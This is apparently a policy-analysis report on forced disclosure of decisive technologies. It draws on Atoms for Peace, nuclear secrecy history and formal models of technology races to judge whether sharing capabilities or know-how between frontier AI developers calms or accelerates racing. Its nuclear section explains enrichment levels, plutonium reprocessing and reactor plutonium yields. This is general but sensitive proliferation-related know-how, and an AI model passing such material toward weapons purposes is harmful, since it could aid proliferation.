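# Forced Disclosure of Decisive Technologies: When It Calmed Rivalry, When It Spread the Technology, and What This Means for Frontier AI

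## What forced disclosure means and how its effects can be judged

Forced disclosure is the release of technical information, or of access to a technology, that its holder would have withheld. A law, a court, a treaty or a victorious power can force it, as can a government that overrules its own secrecy officials. It also happens when researchers publish work despite a state's attempt to stop them. Forced disclosure matters most for decisive technologies, those in which a lead could settle a war or let one country dominate an industry, because their holders have the most reason to keep them secret and rivals have the most reason to worry about that secrecy.

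Most of the evidence comes from four cases of disclosure, largely in the twentieth century. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme that shared civil nuclear technology with other countries. From the 1970s academic researchers published encryption methods that American intelligence officials did not want circulated. The United States agreed with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, to exchange missile launch notices and warning data. After both world wars the victors took German patents and industrial processes, and in peacetime, courts and governments have ordered patent owners to license their competitors. The same issue now arises with frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Methods, models, safety warnings and incident reports already pass between rival companies and states, sometimes against the developer's wishes.

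Advocates of opening a technology have usually promised calmer rivals. Critics have warned that there would be more of them.

### Who does the forcing

The four cases involve different degrees of compulsion, and only some involve much. German firms had no say when the victors took over their patents and copied their factory papers. A company under a compulsory licence, which allows others to use its patented invention without its consent, usually fares better because it can argue its case and collect a royalty, but it cannot refuse. These are forced disclosures in the strict sense. Cryptography is an odd member of the group because nobody made the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, open its files. The agency wanted to keep the subject to itself but lost control of it when university researchers worked out their own ideas and refused to keep them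 secret.

The missile-warning agreements qualify only loosely as forced disclosure. Each government signed because the other did, and the compulsion began afterwards, when armed services had to report launches they might have preferred to keep secret. Atoms for Peace fits even more loosely, because no foreign power forced Washington to adopt it. This report includes it because the president and Congress overrode secrecy rules that Congress had written into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Michael Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the law was strict enough to cut off Britain, which had kept a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war.

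The effects of a disclosure depend partly on whether it was forced. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a general rule that pushes every developer towards openness from a single developer's decision to be open. Under a general rule, firms may invest less in research because they expect to lose their monopoly profits, so technical progress could speed up or slow down overall. When one developer chooses openness, other firms keep most of their incentive to invest, and Bostrom thinks this is more likely to speed progress. In some economic models, however, even one developer's voluntary disclosure leads others to do less research.

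States that reveal secrets by choice also choose when to do so. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between the political advantage of showing a secret military capability and the wartime advantage of hiding it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may have no good countermeasure. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify three situations in which states benefit from revealing: to substitute for direct military action, to lower the risks of brinkmanship, and to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The record of voluntary disclosure therefore consists of cases in which somebody expected to benefit, and Atoms for Peace should be read with that in mind. Forced disclosure partly avoids this bias. A rival may also find it more believable, since a document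 that its owner fought to suppress is less likely to be a boast.

### What can be disclosed

Four different things can pass to a rival, and they work on the rival differently.

*Know-how disclosure* tells others how to build or do something. For example, in 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe wrote a report on gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), the report's specifications later helped Iraqi scientists.

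*Capability disclosure* means showing others how strong or advanced one is without revealing the method. The United States did this when it unveiled the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as one of the country's successes in the late Cold War competition with the Soviet Union.

*Activity disclosure* reveals what a party is doing now. Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air to check that it was not preparing an attack.

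*Safety disclosure* means sharing a technique that makes accidents or unauthorised use less likely. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would fit locks too.

Disclosing know-how helps a rival build the technology sooner. Disclosing a capability changes the rival's estimate of what it faces, and disclosing an activity changes its estimate of what is about to happen. Sharing a safety technique reduces the danger from the rival's own arsenal or laboratory, so even a hostile government may want to share it. Bostrom reaches a similar ranking for AI. Openness about safety techniques seems to him plainly good as long as it doesn't lead to other kinds of openness. He argues that openness about science and source code would make the race closer and leave the leader less room to slow down for safety. Openness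 about capabilities has mixed effects in his view, because it helps governments and societies prepare but may also make competitors hurry.

That proviso about spilling over matters because disclosing one kind of information can reveal another. GE Hitachi planned to enrich uranium commercially with lasers, using a classified method named Silex. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* raises the question of whether a profitable plant would inspire other states to develop laser enrichment, even if the company kept every detail secret. The plant's success would show them that the effort was worth making. Similarly, Dennis points out that builders of atomic bombs have known since 1945 that a bomb can be made. Disclosing a capability thus also conveys a little know-how. Open Skies carried a different risk, because a photograph that shows no bombers on alert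 also shows where the bombers are. Moscow turned the offer down on the ground that the information could make a surprise attack easier, according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic stability*.

### How much a document can teach

Some know-how is hard to transfer. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents and patents do not capture. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell." Carrigan's definition of tacit knowledge comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols, so anyone can copy and store it.

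Nuclear history offers several tests of how much this matters. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One did not bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis, who describes these failures, adds that the designers were trying novel designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only handicap. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort. Much of that time went into creating a nuclear industry from nothing, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

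The Iranian case isolates the role of skill better. Iran's engineers had the materials and designs for centrifuges, but many of the machines flew apart. Carrigan attributes this to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands, which left enough sweat and skin to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The technicians had no instructions to wear fabric gloves. They found the answer by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

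A few weeks is not much of a barrier. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, though it brings more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. An American experiment of the 1960s, Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, points the same way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how three young physicists with no weapons background produced a credible bomb design using only unclassified material. They did not build the bomb, so the result is broadly consistent with the centrifuge story. The need for factories and skilled workers held programmes back for a while, but the need for written know-how never did much to stop them.

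That protection also weakens as manufacturers build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Now laboratories can buy a machine that does it. An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, takes this process close to its limit, because users receive the finished product and need little of the developer's skill to run it.

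### What counts as a good or bad result

Three outcomes matter in judging a disclosure, and the first two come from nuclear strategy. A Carnegie Endowment report (2013) cites the American negotiator Edward Warner, for whom "strategic stability" in its narrowest sense means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its forces.

*Crisis instability* is the failure of the first condition, when a false alarm or the fear of being struck first could start a war. According to a paper from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, pressure builds as each side takes precautions it considers routine, these interfere with political efforts to prevent war, and the generals on both sides want to keep the advantage of surprise.

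*Arms-race instability* occurs when each side speeds up, or cuts safety, because it fears falling behind. The Manhattan Project is an unusual case because only one side was racing. President Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941 on the assumption that Germany was building a bomb, but by Dennis's account the Germans decided at about the same time not to pursue a comparable project. Reliable news of the German decision would have removed the main reason for haste, if officials in Washington had believed it.

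*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts both the pursuit of nuclear weapons and their acquisition. Counting only acquisition would leave out every state that tried to build nuclear weapons and gave up.

A disclosure can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Suppose a treaty compels a state to reveal that it has missile submarines its rival cannot find. The rival then has less reason to strike first in a crisis, because it knows that retaliation would follow. But its admirals also have a strong argument for more submarines and better sonar, so the arms race speeds up. Preventing proliferation can also weaken crisis stability. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes how the United States kept West Germany from seeking its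 own bomb by promising to defend it with American nuclear weapons. To make the promise believable, Washington adopted plans for striking Soviet forces early, which are incompatible with crisis stability.

The essay also raises a doubt about the first two outcomes, because it finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have been the main causes of modern wars. Britain and France, for instance, ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century and did not fight each other. If that is right, a disclosure credited with averting an accidental war may not have averted one. The concepts are still useful, but peace after a disclosure is weak evidence that the disclosure kept the peace. Stronger evidence would show the mechanism more directly, such as a false alarm that an exchange of data cleared up or a weapons budget that fell when a rival's true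 strength became known.

### What would have happened anyway

Proliferation seems easier to measure because it leaves reactors and test sites behind, but its causes are hard to establish. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, finds that civil nuclear assistance raises the risk that weapons will spread, even when the assistance looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The two studies measure slightly different things, since a country can receive training without building a power station. Both face the selection problem, because countries do not receive nuclear technology at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. South Africa illustrates the problem. Carrigan reports that five heads of South African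 laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and that some students went abroad under Atoms for Peace. South Africa later built nuclear weapons. The training surely helped, but the government sent its people abroad because it wanted a nuclear programme, and it already had a core of scientists who understood the theory.

Ideally, we would judge a forced disclosure by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* shows why this is difficult for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Some members never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, or joined under one government and came to regret it under another. All of them have reason to act as if they never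 wanted the bomb, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the data. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matching is a partial remedy. In their study of the treaty, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu paired members with non-members that were similar on other measures, including the estimated likelihood of joining. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse it. But matching only accounts for what researchers can observe, and a secret wish for nuclear weapons is hard to observe. Very few states have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few cases can also change a result.

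Even a recipient with no prior help might have succeeded without the disclosure. It could have stolen the information, as the Soviet Union did, or reached the same result on its own, as the academic cryptographers did.

Five questions therefore apply to each case: what was disclosed, who received it, what compelled the release, what the recipients did next, and what they would probably have done without it. No one can answer the last question with certainty, but the most relevant evidence is what the recipient had decided before the disclosure, the state of its own programme at the time, and what it had already learned from its spies and the open literature.

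A transfer outside the four cases shows how much the last question can change a verdict. In 1982, if press reports are right, China voluntarily gave Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, but by then it had also acquired knowledge of enrichment through A. Q. Khan, who had worked at the European enrichment company Urenco. Its engineers still had to learn for themselves how to make a weapon, and Dennis judges that the Chinese gift had little effect on how fast they did it.

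## How information about a rival changes a technology race

A government that learns how strong its rival is may relax, or it may start cutting corners. Much depends on how close the two are in capability and how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) includes both factors in a formal model. The model covers only the disclosure of capabilities.

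### The model

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each starts with a research capability, x, which represents lasting advantages such as national income and stays fixed during the race. Each then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's s is the probability that this goes well. A winner with s = 0.8 therefore has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, which hurts both states equally.

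Research involves luck, so the better performer does not always win. If d is a state's own performance minus its rival's, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))

where m is *decisiveness*, the strength with which a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain.

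A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is *enmity*, the payoff a state loses when its rival wins safely instead. A state hardly minds who wins if η is close to 0, but if η is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two equal rivals are racing with m = 10, and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 73 per cent. For a state whose performance is 0.5 behind, the same cut raises the chance only from about 0.7 to 1.8 per cent. With m = 1, the cut adds about 2.5 percentage points in either position.

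Whether a state gains by cutting safety depends on what the cut puts at risk. Suppose enmity (η) is 0.9 and two equal rivals both start at a safety level of s = 0.5, so each expects a payoff of 0.275. In a decisive race, with m = 10, a state that drops to s = 0.4 raises its payoff to 0.306. With m = 1, the same cut lowers its payoff to 0.234. In the decisive race the rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach s = 2/(mη). At m = 10 this is 0.22, which means a 78 per cent chance of disaster. Where the formula exceeds 1, as it does at m = 1, both states choose full safety.

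If one state is 0.5 more capable and m is still 10, the equations give the leader a safety level of 0.53 and the laggard 0.18. The leader wins about 81 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 53 per cent. The race is safer because a clear leader can be cautious and still usually win. The laggard is slightly less careful than an equal rival would be, because it will probably lose and its own safety matters only if it wins.

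### What the rivals know

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. With *no information*, a state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. With *private information*, it knows only its own, and with *public information*, it knows both.

A race in which states have no information is never riskier than one in which they have private information, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea what it would gain by cutting corners. Few real governments are that ignorant, and the paper treats the case as a lower bound on risk. Comparing private with public information is more useful here, because disclosure turns one into the other.

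When each state knows only its own capability, strong states choose more safety, while weak ones take more risk because they guess that they are behind. The danger is then that one of these weak states wins. Disclosure lets a strong state see when it is well ahead and can slow down. But it also lets two closely matched states see that a small cut in safety might decide the race, so when capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races.

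Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. With enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, private information is riskier until m reaches about 6, after which public information is riskier. This threshold is specific to those settings. Two equal rivals who know they are equal reduce their safety from 0.44 at m = 5 to 0.22 at m = 10. A state that does not know its rival's capability reacts less to m, because it cannot tell whether the race is close enough for cutting safety to matter.

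*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is more pessimistic. It finds that when enmity is high, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The difference comes from its assumption that the developer with the highest performance is certain to win, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. A leader that knows its rival's capability can therefore be exactly as safe as its lead allows. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.09 allows only 0.1. A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability can't adjust in this way, and if its own capability is 0.95, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 whatever its rival's capability.

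The size of the effect depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they range from 0 to 3, the formulas for infinite decisiveness give a 27 per cent risk of disaster under public information and 13 per cent under private information. If they range only from 0 to 1.44, the risk is about 50 per cent either way. The earlier result is therefore a special case, but it is worrying if AI development resembles that case.

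In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues dispute the 2016 model's prediction that sharing information about capabilities reduces investment in safety. They point out that top AI laboratories publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety. This is weak evidence, because laboratories may spend on safety to please customers or recruits, and nobody can observe how much they would have spent if they had kept their results secret.

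No one can measure decisiveness (m) directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident the participants are about progress. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this change as a rise in decisiveness, and they connect it with the later decision to go ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

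Their 2023 manuscript cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, which implied low decisiveness and favoured openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) instead uses a scenario in which laboratories take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This scenario is not a measurement, but developers who believe something like it will behave as if m were high, and the case for publishing capabilities is then weaker than it looked in 2023.

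### Historical races and an experiment

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer fit the model unevenly. Sputnik fits best, because public news of a close race made the state in second place hurry. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The Soviet launch showed that the two countries were close, and Eisenhower sped up the delayed Vanguard project. A launch attempt failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

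They use the missile race to illustrate the harm that secrecy does, and suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so although fear of a missile gap may have started the build-up, most of it came after Washington knew that it was ahead.

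South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, is a poor example of how hiding a capability can avoid a race. The paper treats the two superpowers as South Africa's rivals, but both had possessed large arsenals for decades, so there was no race with them to avoid. The paper also cites the many states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers and accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be sensible, but those states stay out of the race altogether, which the paper's model does not allow.

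Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end received a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they were level. A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

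The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate measure of appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 80 per cent.

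Falling behind also seemed to make players more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result only just passes the usual statistical test (p = 0.048), and it fails (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly negative. The finding in the paper's title is therefore worth following up but not yet established, though it agrees with the model, in which a player close behind takes more risk than the leader.

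The experiment cannot show whether disclosure helps, because every participant saw the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position throughout. There was no comparison group without this information. Each participant's risk-taking also endangered only that participant, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology may harm the rival as well.

### Transparency and mutual restraint

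In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses once. In a race that goes on for years, information also lets competitors return restraint and respond to cheating. Several economists studied such races in 2026, among them Bruno Biais, Augustin Landier and Xavier Vives in *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race*. Two papers by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh deal most directly with what rivals can see.

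*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Either firm can stop but cannot start again. When the danger is great enough, each would stop if it knew the other would follow. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both do stop. If each finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. With a long enough delay, racing for ever becomes self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain eventually.

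Faster news about a rival can sometimes keep both firms from stopping early. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. With quick detection, a firm loses little by waiting, since it can stop as soon as it confirms that its rival has. Both may then wait. When trust is moderate, more transparency can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection becomes faster still.

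The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the position of AI companies, which often have stronger models in house than they sell. In its model, two firms each choose any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. The firms can *pace*, or advance no faster than safety does. If each sees the other's models only after a lag, L, a firm that cheats can run at full speed for that long and build a lead of L × (1 − g). With safety moving at half the maximum speed and a lag of six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

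How much the lag matters depends on the risk of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version of the model, the risk per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is so profitable that no amount of openness will sustain pacing. If it is at least (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. Between these two thresholds, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range is 0.5 to 1. Even in this range, openness does not guarantee pacing, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

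This gives disclosure a more favourable role than the single-choice model does, but the two results are compatible. Telling two evenly matched rivals that they are close is dangerous if they can only choose how much safety to sacrifice, but less dangerous if each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves expect information to have different effects where agreements are possible.

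Visible restraint by one firm achieves less than a common rule would. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which a firm that credibly commits to going slower also slows its rivals. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

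### Why rivals refuse inspection

Arms control is rare, even though transparency can leave both sides better off. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) attributes this to what has become known as the *transparency–security trade-off*. An agreement to limit arms needs enough inspection to prove that each side is complying, but such inspection can also help an attacker, which was Moscow's objection to Open Skies. An inspector who confirms that a base holds only the permitted missiles also learns how it is guarded and what would disable it. If the least inspection that would prove compliance reveals too much, a state may prefer to pay for an arms race, even when neither side plans to cheat.

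One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had to convince United Nations inspectors that it had given up its banned weapons, but it had reason to fear that what the inspectors saw would help the United States choose targets. Obstruction therefore looked the same whether Iraq was hiding weapons or protecting the regime.

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), single out two features: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors must look closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and doing so exposes much more than they came to check if the technology is widely embedded. Agreements are hardest to reach when both problems occur together.

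AI seems to fit that description, since the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run military systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that states could keep the computing clusters that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of the training clusters would learn little about the military ones. It also argues that the benefits of a treaty would be large enough for states to risk losing some secrets. Governments could test whether the clusters can be kept apart, but the argument about benefits assumes that they already agree about the danger.

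Refusing inspection can also lead a rival to attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that could invest in weapons strong enough to change the balance of power. If its rival could see the investment, the threat of attack would deter the state and there would be peace. If the investment is hard to see, the state may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them only once they are finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack on ambiguous evidence, and it will sometimes attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

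Together with Coe and Vaynman's argument, this suggests that a government may hide its facilities for ordinary defensive reasons and so look as if it has something worse to hide. Activity disclosure would remove the suspicion if it showed that no weapon was under construction but did not reveal where a rival could strike. For companies, the equivalent is an outside evaluator who reports on a laboratory's progress but keeps its methods confidential. Fudenberg and Koh suggest such an arrangement to shorten the lag in their model.

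### The missing transfer of know-how

In most of these models, information about a technology can spread without the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability before the race begins. They mention that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, but states in their model cannot learn from one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other closely for years without copying anything. Real disclosures seldom separate the two so neatly. Even a safety warning can show rivals what is achievable, a problem that *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models.

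The example with m = 10 and enmity of 0.9 suggests how much the omission could matter. A leader 0.5 ahead faced a 53 per cent chance of disaster. If a disclosure gave the laggard enough know-how to draw level, the chance would rise to 78 per cent, because the leader would lose the margin that had let it be careful. With m = 1 the chance would not change, since both would choose full safety anyway. The increase in the first case illustrates Bostrom's worry about publishing science and source code. The calculation leaves out any safety methods that the laggard might learn at the same time.

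In Gan's model, which does include shared know-how, the result is the opposite. Three laboratories compete commercially, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would harm them all. If they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the results matters more than the percentages.

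Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it. None of them can get ahead, so they gain nothing by going faster. And because each discovery moves all three forward, a laboratory that speeds up bears all of the extra danger, not just its own share.

The two results differ because they assume different degrees of sharing. A single transfer lets the laggard catch up with the leader but leaves the prize to be won, so the race becomes closer. Continuously publishing everything removes the prize. In practice, most forced disclosures have been single transfers, such as a set of patents, a batch of reports, or one model. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

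The largest gap in all these models is that the number of competitors is fixed before anyone discloses anything, so none of them can represent a disclosure that creates a new competitor. They can help explain arms-race instability between existing rivals, but not proliferation.

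## Atoms for Peace: what the United States released and why

Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology to new countries, an effect that the race models leave out. In 1953 American law still kept almost all knowledge of nuclear reactors secret. By early 1957 the United States had negotiated agreements to help about forty countries build or run reactors. American officials hoped that the programme would also ease the arms race with the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb.

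### The technology that power and bombs share

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can split when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, so a chain reaction can follow. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot keep a chain reaction going. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors today use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and bombs usually need about 90 per cent, but the same equipment can produce both. A plant that has reached 20 per cent has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

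The other bomb material is plutonium. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays inside the used fuel. Operators can dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called *reprocessing*. They can then put the plutonium into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. A country that has a reprocessing plant and a reactor running on natural uranium can therefore make a bomb without enriching uranium.

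Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and making medical isotopes, while power reactors supply heat for generating electricity. How much plutonium a reactor makes depends largely on its size. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly a gram for each megawatt-day of heat. At 10 kilowatts, it would need more than a thousand years to make enough for one bomb, but at 60 megawatts it could make about 20 kilograms a year, enough for several. Some research reactors are large enough to supply a weapons programme, including the one from which India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

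### Secrecy and the plan for international control

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, argued for openness before the first atomic bomb existed. He urged President Roosevelt to tell the world about the weapon and plan for international control, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was more concerned with winning the war. But according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Bohr persuaded Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two officials in charge of wartime science. They reasoned that other countries would soon be able to build bombs anyway, so shared control was less risky than a race.

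The US government published its first large release, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report, by the physicist Henry Smyth, gave a general account of the Manhattan Project. It covered the production of uranium-235 and plutonium but not the design of the bomb. Officials released it to settle what scientists could discuss in public. Foreign readers, including Soviet engineers who soon had a Russian translation, learned from it which methods had worked.

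Early in 1946 a State Department group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal considered what the United States would lose by disclosing more. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that theoretical knowledge would help a rival rule out unworkable methods and work on several stages at once. This might save the rival a year or so, or no significant time, but the group could not say which without knowing how far the rival had got. The group considered factories and practical experience more important, and these could not be transferred quickly.

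In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the group proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants and control the supply of uranium. The group rejected a ban on bombs policed by inspectors because peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and a single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. The United States would release its knowledge as the authority took up each task. According to the covering letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, there would be at least four stages.

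Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would tell the delegates enough for them to understand its proposals, but would disclose more only after states had ratified a treaty. It would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

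Moscow wanted the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported a Soviet proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Soviet diplomats also insisted on keeping the veto. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others.

That objection had some force. The new authority's first job would have been to survey and take control of uranium, including Soviet uranium, while American bombs and factories stayed where they were. Acheson and Lilienthal's group had presented this order of steps to Americans as a reassurance, because the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down halfway. But a better timetable would probably not have rescued the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's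 *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who had led the Soviet side at the talks, as later saying that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

Congress meanwhile chose secrecy, passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about bombs, nuclear materials or nuclear energy secret from the moment anyone produced it. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) calls such information "born classified". Only the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could release it.

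The commission soon made a small exception and, from 1947, supplied foreign laboratories with radioactive isotopes for research and medicine. According to John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, recipients had to report on their work every six months and open their laboratories to visiting scientists of any nationality, so the exports also let Americans see what foreign researchers were doing. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, thought even this too risky. He worried about a Norwegian request for a tiny quantity of radioactive iron, partly because one of the researchers "could be described as a Communist". By 1951 Britain and Canada were offering isotopes on easier terms, and American secrecy was protecting less and less.

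### Eisenhower's offer and the new law

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. American officials expected it to soon offer other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and they feared a propaganda defeat if the United States had nothing to offer.

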